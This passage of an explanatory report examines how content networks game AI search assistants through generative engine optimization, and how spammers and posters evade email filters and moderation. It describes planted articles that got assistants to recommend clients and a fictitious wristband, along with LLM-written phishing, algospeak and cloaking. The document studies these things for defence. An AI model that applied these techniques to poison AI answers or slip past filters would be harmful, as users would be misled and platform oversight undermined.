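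The placements changed format as Chinese assistants gained web search. *Listicles*, which rank or recommend several products, rose from 16% of placements on the main group of Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025. New accounts wrote most of these listicles. In one campaign, 188 accounts published 1,185 placements for a bicycle brand. Many described the market as "one king and four queens", with the client as king. When asked to rank road bikes, Wenxin repeated this hierarchy in two of three attempts. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

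### What nine assistants cited and recommended

In October 2026, the researchers asked nine assistants ten questions, up to three times each. The assistants were Wenxin, Metaso, 360 AI Search, Tencent's Yuanbao, DeepSeek, Gemini, ChatGPT, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. In nine of the questions, the researchers asked for a recommendation in a category where a network client sells something, such as the best brand of liver pills. They could open 1,580 different pages that the answers cited, and they counted the network's share in three ways.

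| Level | A cited page counts if | All nine assistants | Wenxin | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | a network account published it | 4.5% | 18% | 0% |
| Extended | it meets the strict test, closely matches the title of a network article for the same client, or has a network account in its byline | 7.2% | 22% | 0% |
| Broad | it meets the extended test or names the client that the question was about | 20% | 38% | 16% |

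The strict level misses copies on other websites, while the broad level includes honest journalism about a client. So the 20% is an upper limit on what the researchers could trace, and much of it may have nothing to do with the network. Tang and colleagues say that all nine assistants cite pages attributable to the network, but ChatGPT does so only at the broad level. Baidu owns both Wenxin and Baijiahao, and Wenxin's high share comes mainly from Baijiahao, which supplied 27% of its citations.

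The researchers also tested 14 clients with long-running campaigns. They asked eight assistants one question in each client's category and compared how often the assistants named the client and a leading brand with no link to the network. Across 334 answers, the assistants named the client 52% of the time and the leader 68% of the time. With only 14 questions, this difference could be due to chance. The placements may have helped these small brands come that close to market leaders, but the study doesn't show how often the assistants would have named them otherwise. Some of the clients also had genuine coverage.

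How much a client published made no visible difference to how often the answers named it. In five categories, including exam preparation, the answers named the client at least 79% of the time, while in four others, including cat food, they named it at most 17% of the time. The number of placements over the previous year didn't explain the split. A separate check divided 40 clients into four groups by number of placements. From the group with the fewest placements to the group with the most, the client appeared in 11 of 30 answers, 11 of 29, 5 of 30 and 13 of 30. This is evidence against the idea that clients who buy more placements get more recommendations, but it doesn't show that placements do nothing, because every client in both tests had some.

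Other results fit the view that placements sometimes matter. In the first round of questions, answers named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page named it, and 15% otherwise. When the researchers asked which GEO vendors are good, 21 of 25 answers recommended a vendor that the network advertises. The assistants did better when independent information existed. Of 25 answers about the reliability of a stock-advice firm, 19 mentioned that regulators had penalized it, even though the network had published articles defending the firm.

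The study is narrow, covering one network, a few dozen questions and a single location in the United States. The researchers could not reach Doubao, ByteDance's widely used assistant, from that location. They queried older ChatGPT and Gemini models through APIs, so those results may not match what people see in the current apps.

Chinese state television provided better evidence that placements can change an answer. Its annual consumer-rights broadcast on March 15, 2026, showed a GEO service that got major assistants to recommend a fictitious smart wristband within days. The wristband had no genuine coverage, so the planted articles must have been responsible. One demonstration doesn't show how often this works, and a category with established brands may be harder to enter than one where little has been written.

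### After the broadcast

The broadcast's main example was ranked lists. On the main Bilibili accounts, rankings made up 50% of placement titles in December 2025 and 18% in September 2026. Titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%, and other formats also grew. The number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall.

Among 135 accounts that were active both before and after the broadcast, 60% used fewer ranking titles afterward, and rankings fell from 54% to 40% of their combined placements. But the median account changed little, so some of the overall decline may reflect turnover among accounts rather than existing accounts changing tactics.

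From March to August, 87 of the bicycle campaign's 118 placements were rankings. In the first days of September, 71 of its 80 placements took other forms. Many of these were presented as corrections of misleading rankings or AI answers, and then gave the client's "real" standing. Most of the accounts that posted them had published rankings for the same client in August. On September 2, China's internet regulator had named malicious marketing through GEO as a form of "AI data poisoning" in a bulletin.

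Tang and colleagues don't claim to have shown that this was evasion, though it looks like it. The titles don't show why the network published what it did. Clients may have asked for a different product, for example because buyers had stopped trusting rankings. The researchers' only evidence connecting the September change to the bulletin is the timing. In June, Beijing Youth Daily reported that the business had never gone away and that the exposure had made more people aware of it. Vendors who used to offer to influence AI answers now talked about "source management" and about improving how accurately the models understand a brand.

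### Judging accounts or judging text

Tang and colleagues conclude that platforms should look at who publishes articles and how the accounts are connected. A placement reads like an ordinary article, and its author can change the format in a day, but the pattern of publication had changed much less. Of the Bilibili articles that reappeared on Baijiahao under the same title, 49% did so within an hour. After one Bilibili account posted about a client, another typically followed in about 24 hours, compared with 90 hours if the timing had been random.

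They recommend that AI search tools treat pages from one coordinated group as a single source and merge near-copies before the LLM writes its answer. Under this rule, 188 accounts praising the same bicycle would count as one source. The rule resembles Google's later treatment of bad links, since a wrongly grouped page loses its extra weight but stays online. Platforms could also screen accounts that promote several unrelated clients or copy each other's titles. Baidu has particular leverage because it runs Baijiahao, where 13 of the 62 network accounts that had promoted the clients in the first test were cited, compared with 4 of 391 on Bilibili.

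Coordination may be a durable signal partly because nobody has penalized it much. Operators could hide it by staggering their posts, writing separate titles and giving each account only one client. That would take more accounts and more work per placement, whereas rewording a title takes almost no effort. Account-level signals are therefore harder to game, but nobody has yet measured how much harder.

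Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Flag*, trained a detector to read the text. They first tested existing detectors on 3,200 documents, some of which were optimized for AI search. Many of the detectors seemed to respond more to AI writing than to optimization. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, did well overall, but its false positive rate was 77 percentage points higher on AI-written documents than on human-written ones. GPTZero, another such detector, caught only 7% of the documents optimized by hand.

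Chu and colleagues then trained a detector on pairs of documents so that its score would rise when someone optimized a document for AI search but stay about the same when an AI only polished the grammar. In a later test on 281 optimized pages and 281 ordinary ones, the detector missed 31 optimized pages and wrongly flagged three ordinary ones.

The detector flagged 8.90% of 10,095 pages that Google Search and Gemini had returned for 1,000 real queries. The share was slightly higher for Gemini (9.09%) than for Google Search (8.14%), and it varied greatly by site. The detector flagged none of 613 Wikipedia pages but 11 of 54 Amazon pages. Among pages that gave a modification date, the flagged share rose from 7.02% for 2024 to 12.80% for 2025 and 16.36% for 2026.

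These figures estimate how many pages look optimized, and the detector's remaining bias against AI-written text matters when the true share is small. Its scores on the original test imply that it wrongly flags about 12% of AI-written documents and 1% of human-written ones. If a fifth of web pages were AI-written and none were optimized, it would still flag about 3%. More AI writing would therefore raise the estimate even if GEO didn't increase. If the detector's error rates on live pages match those in the test, this can't explain the whole figure for 2026, because even a web written entirely by AI would produce a figure of only about 12%.

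The rise over time is weaker evidence than the overall figure. Only about a fifth of the pages gave a usable modification date, and that date doesn't show when anyone optimized the page. Chu and colleagues therefore call the rise descriptive, not proof that GEO is spreading. They also warn against using the detector to block pages automatically, because an optimized page may be accurate and useful. Such a detector also can't detect whether a client paid for an article, which is what made the Chinese placements covert advertising.

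### Google's policy and China's campaign

In May 2026, Google changed the opening line of its spam policy. The old version defined spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate Google's systems into ranking content highly. The new one adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". In *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, Schwartz describes the change as a clarification of rules that already applied.

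Google released no enforcement figures with the change, so its effect is unknown. Lowering a site's rank may also affect AI answers less than ordinary results. An audit that Martinez cites found that 53% of the domains in AI Overviews were not in the top ten ordinary results for the same search, and 27% were not in the top 100. Removing a page from the index should work better, but Google first has to recognize the page as spam.

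China's regulator has acted more broadly. On April 30, 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China began a four-month campaign against AI misuse, which also covered disinformation and harm to minors, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The notice, in a translation published by gmt8press, already listed malicious marketing through GEO as a form of data poisoning. The term is a little misleading here, since most GEO changes the text an AI retrieves when it answers, not its training data.

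By September 2, authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Those totals cover every kind of misuse, including impersonation and violent content, and the regulator gave no separate figure for GEO. The best evidence that the crackdown affected GEO is that the bicycle campaign changed the format of its articles that month, though the articles continued. China also has voluntary GEO standards. They cover visibility metrics, vendor contracts, pricing and manipulation, according to Pentzek's *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (2026).

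An older Chinese law, which requires advertising to be identifiable, may be easier to apply. A 2024 enforcement guide extends this requirement to online articles that promote goods without a label. A regulator only has to show that an article is an unlabeled advertisement, not that it is false or that it changed an AI's answer. Tang and colleagues suggest applying the rule to the agencies and their pools of accounts, because removing articles one at a time would be slow when a single client's articles come from nearly 200 accounts.

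## Email spam filters and the checks on who is sending

Email providers have fought spam for more than two decades, so email is a good test of whether enforcement can keep up with evasion. Google says its enforcement has, reporting in 2023 that Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, malware and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), or nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day (SiliconANGLE, 2023). At that rate, about 15 million a day would still get through, and Google can count only the misses it learns about.

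### Scoring the words

Early filters blocked messages containing listed words, and spammers responded with spellings such as "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe", according to MCP Magazine's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003). In *A Plan for Spam* (August 2002), the programmer Paul Graham proposed a filter that learns which words distinguish spam from good mail. It counts how often each word appears in a collection of each, then estimates how likely a message containing that word is to be spam. It combines these probabilities with Bayes' rule, treating each word as a separate piece of evidence.

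In Graham's (2003) mail, a message containing the word "sex" had a 97% chance of being spam, or odds of about 32 to 1, and one containing "sexy" had a 99% chance, or 99 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives about 3,200 to 1 for a message with both words, which is a probability of 99.97%.

Innocent words lower the odds that a message is spam. Suppose "tonight" and two other ordinary words each carry a 5% chance of spam, or odds of 1 to 19. Each one the spammer adds divides the message's odds of being spam by 19. One word leaves the probability of spam at 99.4%, two reduce it to 90%, and three reduce it to 32%. The reader still sees the same advertisement, with a few stray words at the bottom.

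Disguising a suspicious word works less well against a Bayesian filter than surrounding it with ordinary words, because the filter also learns the disguises. Graham's *Better Bayesian Filtering* describes a filter that gave "free" in the body of a message a spam probability of 65% and "free!!" a probability of 99.99%. A spelling that only spammers use becomes strong evidence of spam once the filter has enough examples, whereas ordinary words are weaker evidence because they also appear in legitimate mail.

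Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000. He expected filters that read the message to succeed in the end, since spammers could get around any other barrier but still had to deliver their pitch.

### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modeled the contest between spammers and filters as a game in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), eleven years before Hardt and colleagues published their model of strategic classification. In the 2004 game, only spammers change their messages, so honest senders don't have to fake anything to get through.

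The filter first classifies messages using word probabilities like Graham's. The spammer knows those probabilities and looks for the smallest set of changes that gets a message through. In the main test, the spammer lost 1 point for each added word and gained 20 for each delivered spam, so the spammer would add up to 20 words. The filter's owner then adapts the filter. For each message that looks innocent, the new filter works out which spam messages the spammer would have changed into it and adds up how common those originals are. This makes a message suspicious if it has just enough innocent words to fall below the spam threshold.

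Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 genuine messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table gives the results when blocking a genuine message counted as ten times worse than missing a spam message.

| Filter | What the spammer did | Spams missed (of 481) | Good messages blocked (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | nothing | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | added words | 481 | 2 |
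| Adapted | added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | swapped in synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adapted | swapped in synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Adding words to spam completely defeated the ordinary filter, but the adapted filter recovered all the lost performance. The adapted filter also blocked fewer legitimate messages. If spammers always disguise their spam, a message that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be legitimate.

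As the game continued, spammers added the words that the filter rated most innocent, the filter lowered its rating of those words, and spammers dropped them. The filter then rated the words as innocent again and spammers went back to using them, so the filter's performance swung between two levels indefinitely.

The recovery depends on the filter's owner correctly predicting what the spammer will do, and here the researchers simulated the spammer themselves. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the filter perfectly. Real spammers know less about the filter than the simulated one, but they can try tactics that the model leaves out.

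### From words to senders

Mail providers also keep blacklists of computers that send spam. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how quickly one such list picked up computers in Storm, a *botnet*, or network of hijacked computers, used to send spam. Of 40,864 Storm computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list. Most of those were listed before the researchers saw them receive any orders to send spam. The others on the list were typically added within an hour and a half.

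Blacklists helped create botnets, because once providers blocked known spam computers, spammers needed a steady supply of machines with clean records. Spammers also adapted to filters that read the text. They wrote software to make every copy of a message different and sent more copies to make up for those the filters caught.

A provider can instead judge the domain, the part of an address after the @ sign. A company keeps its domain for years, so the domain can build up a reputation from how much mail it sends and how many recipients complain. A new domain has no record, and providers often limit how much it can send until it has one. But email's original design lets anyone write any address in the "From" line, so a reputation means little until the provider can tell who really sent the message. Three standards deal with this:

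- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them.
- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature to each message. The receiving server checks it against a key that the domain's owner has published, which also shows whether anyone changed the signed parts on the way.
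- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the one in the "From" line. The owner can also ask receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

DMARC is needed because SPF checks a return address that readers normally don't see. A scammer could pass SPF by putting a bank's address in the "From" line and their own domain in the hidden return address. Legitimate mail fails SPF when it is forwarded, because it then comes from a server that isn't on the original sender's list, but its DKIM signature usually remains valid.

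### The bulk-sender rules

For years these standards were optional. Google began requiring some form of authentication for mail to Gmail in 2022, after which the number of unauthenticated messages that users received fell by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced stricter rules for bulk senders, starting in February 2024. Google applies them to anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts, while Yahoo has declined to give an exact number. Bulk senders must use all three standards, make it easy to unsubscribe, and keep spam reports from users below 0.3% of their mail, which means fewer than 15 reports for every 5,000 messages.

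In May 2025, Microsoft introduced a similar authentication rule, with the same threshold of 5,000 messages a day, for its consumer mail services, including Outlook.com and Hotmail. Google tightened its enforcement that November. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, mail that breaks the rules is now subject to temporary or permanent rejection.

Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's figures for the first year. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. Valimail, which sells authentication services, counted 2.5 million domains that adopted authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024.

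These figures show that senders complied, but they don't measure how much less spam people got. A spammer who sets up authentication lowers the count of unauthenticated mail just as a legitimate business does. The drop is also modest compared with the nearly 15 billion messages a day, or about 5.5 trillion a year, that Gmail already blocked.

The complaint limit is harder to meet without real improvement because it comes close to measuring whether people want the mail, which is what the provider cares about. Authentication makes the limit work by tying complaints to a domain that the sender can't disown.

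The new requirements also burden honest senders. In a survey by Mailgun, an email delivery company, 37% of senders had not heard of the requirements. When a message fails one, Google returns an error code that identifies it, so senders can find out what went wrong.

### What a spam message earns

Kanich and colleagues also measured how often spam leads to a sale. They ran some of the computers that relayed orders within Storm and changed the links in the outgoing spam to lead to a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. Over 26 days the botnet sent almost 350 million of these emails. Only 28 recipients tried to buy something, about one for every 12.5 million messages.

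Those orders would have brought in $2,731.88. Hiring someone to send the spam would have cost more than $25,000 at the going rate of just under $80 per million messages. The pharmacy would also have kept about half the revenue, so the spammer would have broken even only if the rate were about twenty times lower. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's operators were sending the spam for themselves at little extra cost. The researchers estimated that they had handled about 1.5% of the botnet's traffic, which would put the whole campaign's sales at around $7,000 a day. They warned against applying numbers from a single campaign to others.

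With margins this thin, even a small increase in cost could make a campaign unprofitable. Some proposals would make sending more expensive by charging for each message or requiring computation. Another approach is to disrupt the sales that spam generates.

### Cutting off payment

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that spammers would find hardest to replace. They studied three months of spam and made more than 100 purchases from the sites it advertised. A few banks processed the card payments for 95% of the drugs, replica goods and software advertised. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) placed the three main banks in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St. Kitts and Nevis.

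A seller can replace a blocked domain in minutes for a few dollars, but replacing a bank takes weeks (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, *Priceless*, 2012). Banks that accept risky merchants commonly hold back 10% of revenue for three to six months, and a seller whose account closes can lose all the money held back.

In 2011 Visa tightened its rules, and brand owners began making test purchases and reporting the bank accounts behind them. McCoy and colleagues tracked what followed through their own purchases from 40 sales programs. After 48 accounts that had drawn complaints went out of use, the program's next sale went through a different bank in 33 cases (69%), and no further purchase succeeded in 10 (21%). For 185 accounts that went out of use without a complaint, the figures were 84 (45%) and 34 (18%). Complaints made sellers much more likely to change banks but hardly more likely to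 stop selling.

The effect on counterfeit software was greater. No further purchase succeeded after 6 of 16 accounts with complaints, compared with 8 of 44 without. The numbers are small, but sellers' own messages support the finding. In November 2011 one program announced that it was closing while it looked for a new way to process payments, and a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the counterfeit-software programs had closed. McCoy and colleagues credited the brand owner's persistence in pursuing every program and then each new account the programs opened. Complaints against pharmacies were less thorough, and the pharmacies were richer and better organized.

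The surviving pharmacies tried to screen out test buyers. Some telephoned new customers or demanded a photo ID, which also blocked real customers. One affiliate, a spammer paid by commission, complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. Other pharmacies told the banks that their drug sales were groceries or cosmetics. This miscoding had been rare in 2010, but it covered nearly 70% of drug transactions in the study's last two months, even though it could bring large penalties.

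### AI-written spam and phishing

Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with Barracuda, an email security company, to estimate how much unwanted email AI writes. The study, described in Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), covered messages from February 2022 to April 2025. The researchers treated everything sent before ChatGPT's release as human-written, which let them measure how often their detectors wrongly flagged human text. By April 2025, AI was writing at least 51% of spam and about 14% of *business email compromise* messages, in which a scammer poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment.

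The lead author told TechRepublic (*AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*) that attackers were using AI mainly to get past filters and remove errors. They also used it to produce many versions of the same message, as Storm's software had done with templates. The sample contained only mail that Barracuda had caught, so it can't show how much AI-written mail got past the filters.

AI makes more difference when it tailors each email to its recipient. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent test emails to about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. Their software searched the web for each address and had an LLM write a message from what it found. Recipients clicked on 10.0% of these emails, compared with 3.9% of generic ones and 24.2% of those tailored by hand.

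The tailored emails cost about $0.03 each, hundreds of times the price of old-fashioned spam. That is far too expensive for selling pills at one sale per 12.5 million messages, but someone trying to steal passwords would pay only 30 cents per click. Czybik and colleagues used only open models on their own machines and regard their result as a lower bound. In a different test, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding and colleagues, 2026) found that AI matched human experts, with 54% of recipients clicking in both groups.

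Criminals seem to have been slow to use LLMs to personalize phishing emails. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared LLM-written phishing emails with real ones reported to an anti-phishing group. Only 8.6% of the real emails counted as personalized, while 75% to 92% of the LLM-written ones did.

Teesside University researchers sent 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4 to three email providers. Yahoo's filter blocked 90% of them, Gmail's 14% and Outlook's 4%. But Yahoo also flagged 58% to 66% of legitimate AI-written emails, so its high block rate may come more from flagging emails broadly than from recognizing phishing.

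LLMs can also filter email. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, detected 97.25% of phishing in a set of 381 emails with no false positives. That set is too small to show whether the false positive rate is low enough for a mail provider. Even if all 381 emails had been legitimate and none had been flagged, the true rate could still be about 0.8%. At that rate, someone who gets 50 legitimate emails a day would lose one every two or three days.

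In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025), newer LLMs were good at detecting phishing but struggled to separate spam from valid mail. Understanding the text better may not solve this, because some people want a newsletter that others consider spam. Complaints and unsubscribe requests help show what recipients want, which the text alone doesn't.

### What authentication does not stop

SPF, DKIM and DMARC show that a domain's owner authorized a message, but not that the owner is honest. A phisher can register a domain that looks like a bank's, set up all three correctly and pass every check. Reputation offers some protection because the new domain has no history, but domains are cheap to replace, and a targeted attack may need only a few messages, too few to reach the 5,000 a day at which the bulk-sender rules begin.

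A hijacked account is harder to catch because its mail passes authentication and benefits from the real owner's good record. The provider must notice a change in the account's behavior or find something wrong in the text, which may contain little that looks suspicious. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) reports that 18% of the malicious emails identified in 2025 were conversational attacks, which typically ask for a reply or a routine business action and need no link or attachment. Czybik and colleagues therefore recommend technical safeguards that limit the damage after someone has been fooled, along with better training and less personal information online.

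## Social media moderation and scam advertising

Social media platforms receive more posts than people could review, so software makes most of the first decisions about what to remove, as it does for ads. Like a spammer, someone who posts banned material wants the software to miss it and people to understand it. But platforms earn money from ads, including fraudulent ones, which gives them a reason to tolerate some ads that break their rules.

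### Matching copies of banned material

When a platform bans an image or video, it can store a *hash*, a short code computed from the file, and compare new uploads with it. An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so platforms use *perceptual hashes*, which stay nearly the same after small edits. Facebook's PDQ, for example, turns an image into 256 ones and zeros. The hashes of two unrelated images differ in about 128 places on average, and Facebook suggested counting two images as a match if their hashes differ in 31 places or fewer. Raising that limit catches more altered copies but also flags more permitted images that look similar.

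After a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the attacker's video within 24 hours. It blocked 1.2 million of them at upload, but about 300,000 appeared on the site before they were removed. People had edited and re-recorded the video, which made copies harder to detect by matching them to known versions, and Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. Matching also can't identify the first copy of a video, or show whether someone is using a clip to praise an attack or to report on it.

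### Classifiers go out of date

For new material, platforms use *classifiers*, programs that learn from posts people have already judged. Like Graham's spam filter, they depend on old examples. According to *HALTT* (2026), research has consistently found that hate speech classifiers lose accuracy sharply on posts from periods other than the one they were trained on.

In *No Time Like the Present*, Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) compared two classifiers using 256,173 comments sent to a large German newspaper, whose moderators had rejected 16,850 of them. One classifier learned only from comments posted before the test period, while the other learned from the same number of comments, about a third of them from the test period itself. The researchers scored both with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines *precision* (the share of flagged comments that were bad) with *recall* (the share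 of bad comments that were flagged).

| Month of the test comments | F1, trained on older comments only | F1, trained partly on comments from the test period |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 |

The gap was widest in March, when the COVID-19 pandemic filled the comments with words absent from the first classifier's training data. People writing about lockdowns weren't trying to confuse a filter, so a platform's classifier can lose accuracy even without deliberate evasion.

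Newer models have the same problem. *ParsHate* (2026) tested a version of Llama 3, an open LLM, trained to detect hate speech on Persian text from 2020 to early 2023. It scored above 88 out of 100 on text from 2020 to 2022, but in the mid-50s to mid-60s on text from 2013 to 2015. Training on all the years raised the overall score from 74.8 to 79.0. Platforms need to judge posts newer than their training data, though, and Justen and colleagues found that classifiers lost much more accuracy on later comments than on earlier ones. Regular retraining helps, but it requires people to keep labeling new posts.

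*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Fifteen had a lower F1 score for hateful posts from 2022 than for those from 2017. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, did best overall, but its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The researchers suggest that the models relied too much on older meanings of words.

That may be true, but F1 also falls when hateful posts become rarer, because the same error rate on harmless posts then produces more wrong flags for each right one. The published scores imply that about half of the 2017 posts were hateful, compared with about 30% in 2022. They also imply that GPT-4o caught about 80% of hateful posts in both years but wrongly flagged more of the harmless ones, up from about 30% to 36%. So for this model, most of the fall in F1 came from the changing mix of posts, and the rest came from the increase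 in wrong flags. The posts were collected to study online attacks, so these error rates wouldn't apply to ordinary conversation.

In a second test, Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined synonym. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict more than 10% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 9% of the time. Training on examples that people had written to fool a classifier didn't reliably help. Three models with further rounds of such training did worse on the Reddit posts than a similar model with only the first round.

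### Coded language

People also use *algospeak*, language deliberately altered so that moderation software misses it but readers still understand it. Each alteration may confuse some readers, and losing them is part of the gaming cost.

Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tried to measure this trade-off in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. They wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19 and altered about 10% to 50% of the words in each, using seven methods that ranged from misspellings to code words. They then asked seven LLMs whether each of the 700 altered statements contained misinformation and, separately, what the original words had been.

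With GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, it took an average of 2.7 code words for half the statements to escape detection. But even with one code word, the model could recover the original in only 40% of cases. Altered spellings were much easier to understand, but the model still caught more than 80% of the statements with the most misspellings, so a writer who wants strangers to understand a post has few ways to avoid detection.

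The test included no human readers, so it probably understates how useful coded language is inside a community. Readers who share a code will understand it better than an LLM that has never seen it, and readers may get the gist of a sentence without recovering the exact word.

Banning words can also push people toward signals that are harder to detect. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes a cycle in which platforms ban terms, users invent replacements, and some of the meaning moves into images and sound. Text filters miss what the images and sound convey, and because the codes keep changing, a fixed set of training examples soon becomes outdated.

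### LLMs that read whole conversations

Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, filters chat messages before other players see them. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covers about 2 million messages recorded from public servers of four games. The filter had masked at least part of 88,273 of them, or 4.3%.

To find what Roblox's filter had missed, the researchers divided the chat into blocks of 50 messages and had gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, assess each block as a conversation. It flagged 7,254 of 38,856 blocks (19%) as unsafe. Not all of these were confirmed, because the researchers checked flagged blocks by hand only until they stopped finding new kinds of harm. They found many real cases, including grooming, harassment and requests for personal information. Roblox's filter caught isolated explicit words but often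 missed harm that developed over several messages.

Kaushik and colleagues also followed 94 Roblox users whose messages the filter had already masked. These users reworded later messages, split them up and tested what would get through. The filter replaces blocked text with symbols, so users could see what had failed and try something else. The researchers chose users the filter had already flagged, so the sample can't show how common this behavior is.

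An LLM can thus catch patterns that a message-by-message filter can't. But the researchers analyzed their recordings afterward, while Roblox would have to check billions of messages a day before anyone saw them. Running the LLM only on conversations flagged by a simpler filter or a user would take less computation, but it would miss cases that neither had flagged.

LLMs also make evasion easier. They can reword every copy of a post, so matching text against known copies is much less useful. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reported in September 2026 that fraudsters were using AI to mass-produce material while frequently changing accounts.

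### Wrongful removals and uneven accuracy

Making moderation stricter means removing more legitimate posts. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimated that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. It had been removing millions of items a day, and even the lower estimate means 100,000 mistakes per million removals. Meta said it would use automatic removal mainly for serious violations and require more confidence before taking posts down.

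Appeals correct only some of the errors. In spring 2020, when the pandemic kept many human reviewers away, YouTube relied more on software and removed about 11 million videos in three months, roughly twice the usual number. Owners appealed about 320,000 removals, and YouTube reversed about half of those, up from about a quarter in the previous three months. The increase suggests that heavier automation produced more mistakes, although reversal rates don't measure error rates directly because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

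The errors also depend on language. The consultancy BSR reviewed Meta's moderation during the May 2021 violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories, and found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. At the time, Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so more hostile posts in Hebrew could go undetected. The results for Persian suggest that a model can do well in a less-resourced language if it has recent local examples, so part of the gap comes from how much platforms spend on collecting them.

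### Scam ads on Meta's platforms

In November and December 2025, Reuters published a series on Meta's handling of scam ads, based on internal documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the articles. In late 2024, Meta staff projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. They also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. That figure counts each time an ad appears, and averages four to five a day for each of Meta's roughly 3.35 billion daily users. Staff estimated that these higher-risk ads brought in about $7 billion a year.

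Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a "selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He added that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its software put the probability of fraud at 95% or more. If the software gave 1,000 advertisers a 90% probability and was accurate, 900 of them would be fraudsters. Meta would let them all keep advertising to avoid banning the 100 honest ones. The high threshold protected Meta's revenue as well as honest advertisers. In early 2025, according to Reuters, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue, including revenue from legitimate ads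 blocked by mistake. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said this number came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

Meta charged higher prices in its ad auctions to suspected scammers who fell below the threshold. This keeps a scammer out only if the penalty is greater than the profit. If showing an ad a thousand times costs $10 and brings in $12 for a scammer, a $3 penalty makes the ad unprofitable. A scammer who brings in $20 will pay the penalty and keep advertising, and so will an honest advertiser who can afford it. Stone said that scam reports fell in tests after the change and that ad revenue fell slightly.

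Meta missed some scams for reasons unrelated to its software's certainty. When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff concluded that only 23% broke the company's written rules. Meta also made poor use of user complaints, which email providers treat as one of their best signals. In 2023, staff estimated that users were sending about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them.

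Scammers, meanwhile, used tools that made fraudulent ads look harmless. One method is *cloaking*, in which a page shows reviewers something innocent and other visitors the scam. A consultancy that Meta hired to study advertising from China also found fake or stolen accounts and AI-generated identity documents.

The Chinese ads are the best evidence that Meta could have done more. Scams and other banned content brought in 19% of Meta's Chinese ad revenue before a special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble efforts against scams worldwide.

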